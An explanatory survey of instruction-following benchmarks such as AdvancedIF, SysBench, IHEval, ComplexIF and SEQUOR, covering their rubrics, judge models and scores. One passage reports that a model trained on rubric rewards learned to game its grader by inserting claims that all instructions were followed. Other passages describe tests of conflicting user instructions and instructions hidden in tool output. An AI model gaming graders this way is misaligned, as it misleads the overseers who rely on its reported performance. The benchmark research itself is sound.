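A worse version of question 2 would be "Is the language fun and suitable for children?" This tests two things, and "children" could mean four-year-olds or fourteen-year-olds. A judge could also fail a clear answer for not being fun, which the prompt never required. Question 2 itself gives the age, tests only vocabulary and specifies how to judge a word like "gravity".

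*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubric writers at Surge look for such problems. The writer grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge model gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged "his heart". The repaired criterion specified the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words, and the judge then graded both versions of the answer correctly.

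Mehta and colleagues also warn against splitting a rubric too finely. If the museum asked separately whether the answer mentions the Moon, gravity and the sea, an answer claiming that the Moon's gravity blows the sea away would pass all three. Question 4 avoids this by testing the whole claim.

### The dialogues in AdvancedIF

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Meta released in November 2025, applies rubrics to 1,645 dialogues. Experts working through Surge wrote all the prompts and rubrics.

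| Category | Dialogues | Average criteria | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single requests | 402 | 7.44 | 1.00 |
| Context carried over turns | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 |
| System prompts | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 |

The complex single requests in AdvancedIF each combine at least six instructions about things like tone, length, format and what to leave out. Some ask the model to answer as a particular character or for a particular audience, so the benchmark also tests roles outside system prompts.

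In the carried-context dialogues, the last reply depends on earlier messages. In an example from Surge, a user planning a trip to Florida has a 6 pm dinner 40 minutes from the hotel. Three messages later, the user moves dinner to 6:15 and wants to be back at the hotel by 8. The model has to work out that the user must leave dinner by 7:20.

This category resembles an earlier benchmark, *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a separate rubric for each conversation. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists the four skills MultiChallenge tests as retaining instructions, recalling information that the user only implies is relevant, revising a text repeatedly, and staying consistent rather than giving in to the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score when MultiChallenge was released, at 41.4%.

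For each multi-turn dialogue in AdvancedIF, an expert chatted with a language model and then wrote the final request. The expert also wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria, which other people reviewed over several rounds. The criteria apply only to the final reply, which is the only part the model under test writes.

The grader is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives the conversation, the reply and the whole rubric, and judges all the criteria in one go, so its verdict on one might influence the next. A reply passes only if it meets every criterion. One sample reply in the paper, a list of hikes in the Ozarks, meets six of its seven criteria but would fail because its headers are only bold when they should also be italic and underlined.

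### Scores with and without much reasoning

He and colleagues tested several leading models from late 2025, some also in a "minimal-thinking" version that reasons less before answering. The table gives task-level pass rates in percent, and the average weights the three categories equally.

| Model | Single requests | Carried context | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
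| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 81.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, minimal thinking | 82.2 | 74.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal thinking | 67.2 | 60.7 | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, minimal thinking | 66.9 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

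He et al. conclude that extensive reasoning helps models follow instructions. Their scores support this mainly for single requests, where minimal thinking lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 11.3 points and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 9. On system prompts, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by more than a point.

Longer rubrics partly explain the low scores on system prompts. If failures were independent and every rubric had the average number of criteria, GPT-5 would meet a single criterion with probability 0.869^(1/7.44), or about 98%, on single requests. The same calculation gives about 97% on system prompts and 95% on carried context. By this rough measure, GPT-5 found it harder to keep track of a conversation than to follow a system prompt.

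Rubric length also helps explain why scores are much lower on ComplexConstraints, Mehta and colleagues' own benchmark, which has 75 single-turn prompts with about 21 criteria each. In June 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the prompts, GPT-5.5 passed 38.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 34.9%. If failures are independent, a 40.4% pass rate again corresponds to about a 96% chance of meeting each criterion.

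Later scores on AdvancedIF are scarce and hard to compare. LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists only two models, with scores Microsoft reported itself of 85.0% for MAI-Thinking-1 and 71.4% for MAI-Code-1-Flash. The leaderboard doesn't specify whether these are shares of prompts passed or of criteria met, and the two can differ widely. *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports that 84.2% of criteria were met. If failures were independent, that would mean passing only about 27% of prompts, since AdvancedIF averages about 7.6 criteria per prompt.

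### Keeping only the prompts that a model failed

Surge's experts collected the prompts adversarially, keeping a prompt only if a model's reply broke an instruction. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

Suppose people send 1,000 ordinary requests to one model, which fails on 100, and a benchmark consists of only those 100. A second model fails on 30 of the original 1,000, including 25 that are in the benchmark. It scores 75% on the benchmark but handles 97% of the original requests correctly. Experts wrote AdvancedIF's prompts to be difficult, so the gap could be larger for AdvancedIF.

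The rule also affects comparisons between models, because prompts that one model fails are probably harder for closely related models than for models with different training. He and colleagues don't name the model that the experts used, so it's hard to know which developers this puts at a disadvantage. The benchmark is still useful for finding weaknesses, and *ComplexIF* (2026) builds harder tasks from some of its prompts.

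### How often the graders agree with people

He and colleagues also trained their own grader, using rubrics that Surge's annotators had applied by hand, giving a reason for each verdict. They measured how well several graders matched human labels on held-out examples, using the F1 score (1 is perfect).

| Grader | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, off the shelf | 0.515 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, trained on human gradings | 0.656 |
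| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, off the shelf | 0.723 |

Surge advertises the trained grader as 41% better than ordinary prompting. That figure is correct relative to Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, but o3-mini did almost as well as the trained grader with no special training.

A score of 0.723 isn't great for the benchmark's official grader. F1 doesn't translate directly into a share of wrong verdicts, but under all-or-nothing grading, one mistaken "no" is enough to fail a perfect reply. The 2.4-point difference between GPT-5's two versions could easily be smaller than the grader's errors. (*RubricEval*, which tests rubric graders more broadly, takes over half of its criteria from AdvancedIF.)

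Models can learn to exploit a rubric grader, just as they exploit a verifier. When He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on rubric rewards, it started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies. The untrained grader was especially easy to exploit. When asked for a party invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points, a model trained with that grader gave a series of rewrites and notes on its punctuation in a single reply.

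The researchers added two criteria to every training rubric: the reply must contain no strange artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and it must not break off in the middle. With these criteria and the trained grader, the model's AdvancedIF average rose from 51.4 to 58.1. In that run, the model was rewarded only when it met all the criteria. When it was rewarded for the share it met, its average was lower, at 53.6, but it scored higher on carried context (64.4 against 56.4).

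### System rules over five turns in SysBench

AdvancedIF grades only the last reply, so it can't show whether a model obeys its system prompt throughout a conversation. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, has the model answer all five user messages in each of 500 conversations. The team, from Peking University and the Chinese AI company Baichuan, started with real system prompts, which annotators refined.

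The constraints cover actions, content, background, role, format and style. One action constraint requires the model to add 1 to the correct answer to any maths problem, so it should answer "3" when asked for 1 + 1. About a fifth of the user messages conflict with the system prompt. For example, a system prompt for a policy adviser requires a serious refusal if anyone brings up tax evasion, and the user asks about the penalties for it.

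GPT-4o grades each reply using a human-written checklist for that message, and its grades matched human ones more than 94% of the time. SysBench reports constraint-level and task-level pass rates, plus a session stability rate, which is the average share of turns a model completes before its first failure. A model that first fails on turn 3 of a five-turn conversation scores 2/5, even if turns 4 and 5 are perfect.

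GPT-4o had the highest constraint-level rate (87.1%) and stability rate (54.4%), but its task-level rate of 76.4% was just behind GPT-4 Turbo's 76.6%. GPT-4o graded itself, which isn't ideal because judges can favour models like themselves, though the checklists limit how much this matters.

The stability rate makes models look more forgetful than they may be. GPT-4o's score falls from 76% to about 32% when all five turns must be right, but a model with a constant 76.4% chance of passing each turn would get all five right only about 26% of the time if failures were independent. An experiment by Qin and colleagues gives better evidence that earlier turns matter. Replacing the model's previous replies with correct ones improved later replies, mostly in conversations where each message built on the ones before, which suggests that models partly repeat their own mistakes.

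Role constraints appear easy in SysBench. GPT-4o met 93.5% of them, its highest rate for any constraint type. The much weaker Qwen2-7B met 81.0%, but only 43.3% of style constraints. However, the paper's sample questions for roles are "What is your name?" and "Who are you?" A model can state its assigned name and then talk nothing like the character, so these scores probably overstate how well models keep to a role.

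### When the user contradicts the system prompt

In SysBench, GPT-4o's task-level rate was only slightly lower on user messages that conflicted with the system prompt (71.4%) than on compatible ones (77.8%). This gap somewhat understates the effect of conflict, because a reply to a conflicting message only has to satisfy the system prompt, while other replies also have to do what the user wants.

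*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of conflict more carefully. Its 3,538 examples test the instruction hierarchy, in which system prompts have the highest priority, followed by user messages, earlier conversation, and the output of tools such as web search. Each of its nine tasks comes in three settings. The reference setting puts all the instructions into one user message, the aligned setting spreads compatible instructions over different levels, and the conflict setting adds a lower-priority instruction that contradicts a higher one. The reference setting shows whether the model can do the task at all. This matters because testers can confuse a failure to respect priority with a plain failure to follow instructions, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) point out in *IH-Challenge*.

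In an IHEval example from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system prompt forbids commas, but the user asks for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan with at least three commas. Programs can grade all nine IHEval tasks because the requirements are limited to things like formats, passwords and answers that can be checked against a key. IHEval therefore tests which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict, but not whether the model maintains a tone or character.

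| Model (2024 versions) | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

On single-turn formatting rules like the one about commas, even GPT-4o fell from 89.0 to 49.5. In multi-turn formatting tasks, the models in IHEval's main comparison averaged 59.5 when only the earlier turn contradicted the system prompt and 17.7 when the current message also contradicted it.

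Models also responded to forceful wording, whoever it came from. On a task of extracting verbs from a text, the average score was 31.8 when the system prompt and the user both used mild wording, but 9.3 when the user's conflicting instruction was stricter. Stating the order of priority in the system prompt only raised Llama 3.1 70B's average from 14.0 to 17.1.

IHEval treats every system instruction as binding, which is open to objection because a developer may intend a formatting rule only as a default that users can change. It also discourages replies that ask the user for clarification, even though asking is sometimes sensible. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) still uses the benchmark, and divides the conflict score by the reference score to separate obedience from ability. The resulting ratio for GPT-4o is 76%.

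### Newer models on IH-Benchmark

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a successor from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations five times each on conflicts between system prompts and users, and separately on conflicting instructions hidden in tool output. The system-prompt part has 499 conflicts. Some users ask outright for something forbidden, while others make an innocent-looking request that invites a violation, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt bans the word "example".

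The average score on these conflicts was 84.6%, compared with 96.6% on similar requests without a conflict. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and Qwen3-235B scored 60.4%. GPT-5.4 passed only 4.9% of the prompts on Mehta and colleagues' ComplexConstraints, so obeying the right instruction in a conflict seems to be a different skill from meeting twenty constraints at once. However, the two tests may have used different reasoning settings.

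Models averaged 93.8% in the category that covers staying on permitted topics and avoiding disparaging remarks. They scored lowest, at 53.2%, on obeying a ban on using any tools.

As in IHEval, the wording of the system prompt made a big difference. On requests that directly challenged a rule, models averaged 78.3% when the system prompt stated the rule plainly. Adding an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised the average to 93.2%. When the system prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, the average dropped to 85.0%. To pass, a model then had to give that refusal as well as obey the rule, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the rule more often.

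Programs grade most of the 2,688 scenarios, and judge models with rubrics help with 1,103 of them. The judges' pass-or-fail verdicts were correct on all 300 replies that people had labelled. That is far better than o3-mini's agreement on AdvancedIF, probably because each judge here handles a narrow question, such as whether a reply discusses a forbidden topic. If the 300 replies were representative, the judges' error rate could still be up to about 1%.

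## Several constraints, steps and turns at once in ComplexIF

AdvancedIF counts every criterion in a rubric separately, but some constraints depend on others. If the museum's guide gets the cause of the tides wrong, it's unclear how much credit the guide deserves for then describing the effect. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke et al., 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a benchmark for such cases. It has 1,150 instructions, which people wrote by adapting real requests and older test prompts, and 5,306 yes-or-no questions for grading the answers.

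### Constraints that depend on each other

ComplexBench combines constraints in three ways. "And" means that several apply at once, as when the guide has to address ten-year-olds and use exactly three bullet points. "Chain" means a series of tasks in a set order, such as giving the cause before the effect. "Selection" means that a condition decides which requirement applies, such as "if you mention the Moon, end with a question". Instructions can also nest these types, for example by putting a chain inside one branch of a selection.

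A model can avoid the museum's condition by leaving out the Moon. In one ComplexBench instruction, the condition depends on the input instead. The model has to describe a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise, so one of the two requirements always applies.

Now suppose the guide explains, in three friendly bullets, that wind pushes the sea up the beach and that the water therefore rises and falls twice a day. A grader might ask whether the answer sounds like a guide, has three bullets, gives the right cause and then describes the effect. Taken separately, the verdicts are yes, yes, no and yes, or 75%. In ComplexBench, questions about a later step depend on those about the earlier one, so the wrong cause also turns the last "yes" into a "no", and the score is 50%. For a question q, the rule is

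r′(q) = r(q) ∧ r(p₁) ∧ r(p₂) ∧ …

Here r is the verdict on a question by itself, p₁, p₂ and so on are the questions that q depends on, and ∧ means "and". In a selection, every question about a branch depends on whether the model took the right branch.

The rule makes sense when one step uses the output of another, since a perfect translation of a wrong summary is of little use. It is harsh when the steps come in order but don't depend on each other. Another ComplexBench instruction asks for the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its impact. A model that gets the year wrong also loses credit for a good account of the impact. Wen and colleagues compared the scores with human preferences on 500 pairs of answers and found that the rule modestly improved agreement, from 57.4% to 61.4%.

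The rule also makes chains and selections look harder than they are, because one early mistake can count several times. This explains part of the decline in GPT-4's scores. The November 2023 version, which had the best overall score in 2024, scored 88.1% on "and" instructions, 76.6% on chains, 76.5% on selections and 67.5% on instructions that combined the two. GPT-4 was also the main judge.

The annotators had made the first of two branches the correct one about 70% of the time, so a model could do well on selections by always choosing it. Wen and colleagues therefore made a separate test for selections by editing the conditions to produce groups of versions in which each branch was correct at least once. A model got credit only if it handled every version in a group. On nested selections, GPT-4 did this for 14.9% of the groups.

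### One more constraint at each level

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how many constraints a model can handle by adding them one at a time. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes "Recommend me 5 Chinese films" at level 1, gains "released before 1990" at level 2, and gains further constraints up to level 5. The museum could start with the question about the tides alone and add constraints in the same way.

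FollowBench reports both pass rates and the number of consecutive levels a model passes, counting from the first. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 consecutive levels in 2023. A model can pass higher levels than this score suggests, because one that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 scores only 2. When GPT-4 failed a level, the failure carried over to higher levels only 42.2% of the time.

The series of prompts also helps with grading. Jiang and colleagues gave the judge model every earlier version of the prompt so that it could identify the constraint added at each level. The judge then agreed with the majority of three human experts on 88 of 100 answers, compared with 79 when it had only the final prompt.

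GPT-4's task-level pass rate fell from 84.7% with one constraint to 61.9% with five, while its constraint-level rate fell from 84.7% to 72.3%. If failures were independent, a constraint-level rate of 72.3% would give a task-level rate of 0.723⁵, or about 20%. GPT-4's failures were therefore heavily concentrated in the same answers.

Both benchmarks remained in use after newer models replaced the ones originally tested. For example, *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) includes both among its tests.

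### How ComplexIF builds a conversation

*ComplexIF* spreads constraints over a conversation and grades only the last answer, which has to meet all of them. Its verifiable split, which programs grade, comes from an automatic process:

1. Topic bank: a language model takes requests from three older benchmarks and strips out every requirement about the output, leaving only the task.
2. Constraint sampling: the process draws one to three constraints from IFBench and fills in details such as keywords and counts. Six constraints that leave no room for anything else, such as replying only with a), b), c) or d), never appear with another.
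3. Simulated user: a model plans the user's side of a conversation with 4 to 10 turns. It can request only content, so that it doesn't contradict a format constraint.
4. Placement: the first constraint goes into the opening message and any others into later ones. A model rewrites each message to sound natural.
5. Check on the rewriting: a program discards the task if any number or quoted phrase has changed. Even writing "eight" for "8" is enough.
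6. Conversation: a strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant. The simulated user adapts each planned message to what the assistant has just written.
7. Solvability filter: the strong model writes up to eight final answers, and the task stays only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

The fifth step can miss changes in meaning. If a rewrite turned "exactly 3" into "at least 3", the number would stay the same, so the program would accept it. The solvability filter might not catch the mistake either, since one of eight answers could easily contain exactly three by chance.

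These steps left 2,243 tasks, from which the team selected 1,245 with a more even mix of constraints and conversation lengths. In one task, the user asks for a poem containing the quoted words "land", "river" and "forest", with an unquoted explanation after each. Two turns later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. The final message asks only for a more timeless and elegant version, but the poem must still follow both earlier rules. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program marked its response as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the right word every time.

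A separate rubric split has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF prompts, with new topics and criteria. Programs check about a fifth of the criteria, and three judge models grade the rest.

### Results for 14 models

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the verifiable split, at 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. The table shows task-level pass rates in percent for some of the models. The rubric scores are averages over the three judges.

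| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | Whole verifiable split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 18.2 | 60.1 |
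| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 64.5 |

Many of the constraints are hard even alone. The hardest requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models never managed it in 369 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. Models met 90.6% of rubric criteria, which were much easier, but rubric tasks have 6.8 criteria on average, so occasional misses still add up. The average task-level rate fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% on the 24 tasks with 15 to 20.

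The main comparison isn't quite fair, because the proprietary models could reason before answering and most of the open-weight models couldn't. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the verifiable split, which would put it second in the table, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 16.0% to 28.0%, and GPT-OSS 120B went from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. Without reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored only about 7 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one. Reasoning also increased the Qwen models' typical output from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

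### How failures add up

The task-level rate falls steeply with each added constraint, but the constraint-level rate averages 33.4% on tasks with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three. *ComplexIF* concludes that extra constraints give the model more chances to fail without making the others harder to meet. This is less certain because the solvability filter is more likely to discard a hard constraint when a second one comes with it. The constraints that remain in longer lists may therefore be easier, which could hide any added difficulty from combining them.

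If failures were independent, a model's chance of meeting all three constraints would be the cube of its constraint-level rate. This has to be calculated for each model before averaging, as in the last column here. Cubing the average rate instead gives 0.376³, or 5.3%, which is too low because models differ. For example, on three-constraint tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of constraints and Qwen3 32B met 26.5%. The cubes of these rates are 22.1% and 1.9%, which average 12.0%, while the cube of their average is only 8.2%.

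| Constraints per task | Average constraint-level rate | Average task-level rate | Task-level rate if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 20.5 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 37.6 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

Models still did better than they would if their failures were independent. After excluding 77 tasks that several models didn't answer, *ComplexIF* reports an average difference of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. Models probably did better because tasks differ in difficulty, just as models differ in ability. The 14 models all failed the same 36.0% of tasks and all solved the same 3.9%. When failures are concentrated in the hard tasks, models complete more of the other tasks perfectly.

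Assuming independent failures is therefore a useful rough guide to how fast pass rates fall, but it's too pessimistic for long lists of constraints. If the same assumption is used to estimate the chance of meeting one constraint from a task-level pass rate, the estimate will usually be too high.

### Ten turns and fifty turns

ComplexIF found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 turns. The estimate was a gain of 0.53 points per turn (standard error 0.46), so a fall of more than about two points over the whole range is unlikely. Models also met constraints from the opening message about as often as they met recent ones.

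Much longer conversations give a different result. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 50-turn conversations. They took 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns", and dropped those that models usually follow without being told. A simulated user asks a new question at every turn, and a judge model checks whether each reply meets all the constraints then in force. The table shows the change in pass rate from the first turn to the last, in percentage points.

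| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | −26.1 | −10.5 |
| Three, from the first turn | −37.5 | −24.4 |
| One, with a replacement every 10 turns | −22.7 | −11.5 |
| One at first, then another every 10 turns up to three | −65.4 | −40.0 |
| Random additions and replacements | −27.2 | −9.0 |

The 11% and 40% drops in the paper's abstract are close to the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, and the average model did far worse.

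The fall of 65.4 points partly reflects the growing number of constraints, since these conversations start with one and end with three. But after the third was added, models did worse than in conversations that had three from the start, so adding constraints gradually seems to make them harder to follow.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the declines either. When a new constraint replaced the old one, the average pass rate jumped back to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, and then fell again.

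In ComplexIF, a strong model has already written the assistant's earlier replies, and in the poem task those replies follow the rules. In SEQUOR, the model under test writes all 50 replies itself, so one lapse can become an example for the next reply. SysBench found that replacing a model's earlier replies with correct ones improved its later replies. ComplexIF may therefore miss a kind of decline that users would see.

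When a SEQUOR conversation becomes too long for a model, the oldest messages drop out, and these can include the only statement of the constraint. GPT-OSS 120B's conversations with one constraint averaged 95,000 tokens, and most of the models had limits between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Lost messages can't explain the decline when constraints were randomly added and replaced, because every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

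The judge, GPT-OSS 120B, rejected 11.5% of answers that another model had written to meet a constraint, but accepted only 0.7% of those written to break one. Scores may therefore be too low throughout, especially with three constraints, though a constant error rate wouldn't make them decline over time.

### What the solvability filter selects

A solvability filter removes impossible tasks, which would otherwise lower every model's score. However, passing once in eight attempts is a weak guarantee. If the generator succeeds on a task 5% of the time, that task still has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of passing the filter, so the benchmark can contain tasks that its own generator nearly always fails.

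The filter also favours the generator. Suppose two models each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate tasks, including 450 that both solve. If the first model does the filtering, the benchmark keeps only the 600 tasks that model solved. The first model then scores 100% and the second scores 75%, although they did equally well on the full set. AdvancedIF uses the opposite filter, keeping prompts that a model failed.

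On the verifiable split, models that generated tasks seem to have only a limited advantage. GPT-5.4 generated 1,010 of the 1,245 tasks but isn't among the 14 models evaluated, and the two Gemini models lead without having generated any. The choice of generator still affects difficulty, since nearly all the models scored higher on Claude Opus 4.6's tasks, by up to 12 points.

The rubric split is more of a concern because Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first on it, also wrote the user's messages and the criteria, played the assistant, produced the answers used to filter the tasks, and served as one of the three judges. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 3.6 points on average, and it still leads by 1.6 and 3.2 points under the other two judges, so self-grading doesn't fully explain the result. But switching judges doesn't remove any effect of using Claude's answers to select the tasks.

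*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large such an advantage can be. It had seven models write tests, and divided each model's score on its own test by the group's average. This ratio was higher than the same ratio on human-written tests by an average of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. Most of the difference came from wrong answer keys, because models tended to repeat their own mistakes. ComplexIF's rubrics have no such answer key. The other two sources, choice of questions and writing style, added about 0.045 in maths and 0.014 in language understanding. On an average score of 64.5%, that would add roughly 3 points or 1 point. *SILENCER*'s tests were very different from ComplexIF's, but an effect of that size could account for much of Claude's lead.

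Self-grading adds to the problem. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for translation, translate them and grade the results. Claude Opus 4 ranked higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts, by 0.09 places with an independent metric and by 0.55 places when each model graded its own test. The study mostly covered languages with little training data, where each model's writing is more distinctive, so the effect may be smaller in English.

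A sensible remedy is to use several generators. Yuan and colleagues combined and corrected tests from different models, which raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. SEQUOR's filter also uses several models. It keeps a set of three constraints only if, on at least 70% of the sample tasks, three judges agree that at least one of four models met all the constraints. But those four models are fairly small, so the filter may remove combinations that only stronger models can meet.

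### Order and conflicts in MOSAIC

The order of constraints can matter even within a single message. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MOSAIC, a set of 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. Each prompt lists 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21, in shuffled order. The researchers, from the bank Capital One, tested seven models in November 2025.

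The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones. The first pattern is hard to interpret because every prompt has a first constraint but only the longest lists have a twentieth, so a model that struggles with long lists will score lower at late positions even if position itself has no effect. The second pattern is more convincing because it goes against this bias. Claude and Gemini also did unusually well at position 19 and much worse at position 20, but if list lengths are evenly spread, only about 200 prompts have a twentieth constraint.

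Purpura and colleagues also looked for pairs of constraints that help or hinder each other. For nearly all the models, responses that used the required keywords were less likely to meet a readability target (the correlation was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral). This makes sense if the keywords are long or technical. Qwen3 had trouble combining a JSON response with a special marker at the start (−0.53). Those two requirements nearly contradict each other, since text before a JSON object normally makes the output invalid.

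Some of the positive correlations are less informative. The highest, 0.87, is between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language in DeepSeek-R1 8B's answers. That model met both constraints more than 99.8% of the time, and each constraint appears in about 2,000 prompts, so the correlation depends on a handful of failures.

In MOSAIC, nearly all the models met a smaller share of constraints when a prompt had more than 15. That share stayed flat in ComplexIF, but ComplexIF stops at three constraints on its verifiable split and filters out combinations that its generator can't satisfy. MOSAIC has no such filter. A prompt with 20 of its 21 constraints has about a 90% chance of including any given conflicting pair, so some of the decline probably comes from prompts that no model could fully satisfy.

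## The same requirement in different words in IFEval++ and WISE

A model can pass an IFEval prompt and still fail a close variant of it, but IFEval can't detect this because it has only one version of each prompt. Two newer benchmarks measure how often this happens. Dong and colleagues released IFEval++ in December 2025 and presented it at the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026. It adds nine variants of every IFEval prompt, some of which slightly change what the prompt requires. WISE, from October 2026, changes only the wording.

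### Ten versions of each prompt

In a small initial experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and replaced the number with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, using "at least", "at most" and "around" in turn. Qwen3-8B's results were erratic. Even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make it fail many of the prompts.

For IFEval++, a language model wrote three types of variants, with three variants of each type. One original prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

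| Type of variant | Example | What happens to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks for a "blog-style article" on sleep strategies, still with at least 400 words | It stays the same |
| Distractor | Keeps the prompt and adds that the answer should be plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | It stays the same, but there is now another one |
| Reconfiguration | Asks for around 450 words | It changes |

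Some constraints, such as a requirement to answer in JSON, have no setting to change, so the third type changes the task. The verifier doesn't check distractors, so a model that leaves out the blank lines can still pass.

A model gets credit for a case only if it passes all the versions:

reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, otherwise 0

Here yⱼ is the answer to version j, and passed(yⱼ) is 1 if that answer meets every constraint under IFEval's strict scoring. The benchmark's score is the average over its 541 cases. With k = 1, this is the ordinary IFEval score. IFEval++ mainly uses k = 10.

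### Checking the variants

A model that writes variants can make mistakes, such as adding a distractor that contradicts the original constraint. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini check each variant. They included the verifier's source code in the prompt so that GPT-5-mini could compare the variant's wording with what the code would test.

To measure the checker's recall (the share of flawed prompts it catches), they had a model write flawed prompts. The checker caught 898 of the 900 they used while refining its instructions, and then 2,997 of 3,000 others. Accidental mistakes may be subtler than planted ones, so recall on the real variants could be lower.

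Even a few flawed variants matter because one variant that is impossible to satisfy makes its whole case impossible to pass. If a random 1% of the 4,869 variants were flawed, about 9% of the cases would be affected.

IFEval's original prompts had flaws too. One asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while its verifier required fewer than six. Another banned commas but told the model to repeat a request that contained them. Dong and colleagues revised about 50 of the 541 prompts, mostly to spell out requirements that the verifier already enforced, such as that an answer in all capitals should be in English.

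### Results for 46 models

The evaluation covered 20 proprietary and 26 open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The first column of numbers in this table gives the pass rate on the original prompts. The other columns give the percentage of cases in which the model passed the original and every variant of the given type, or all ten versions.

| Model | Original only | With 3 rephrasings | With 3 distractors | With 3 reconfigurations | All ten |
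|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

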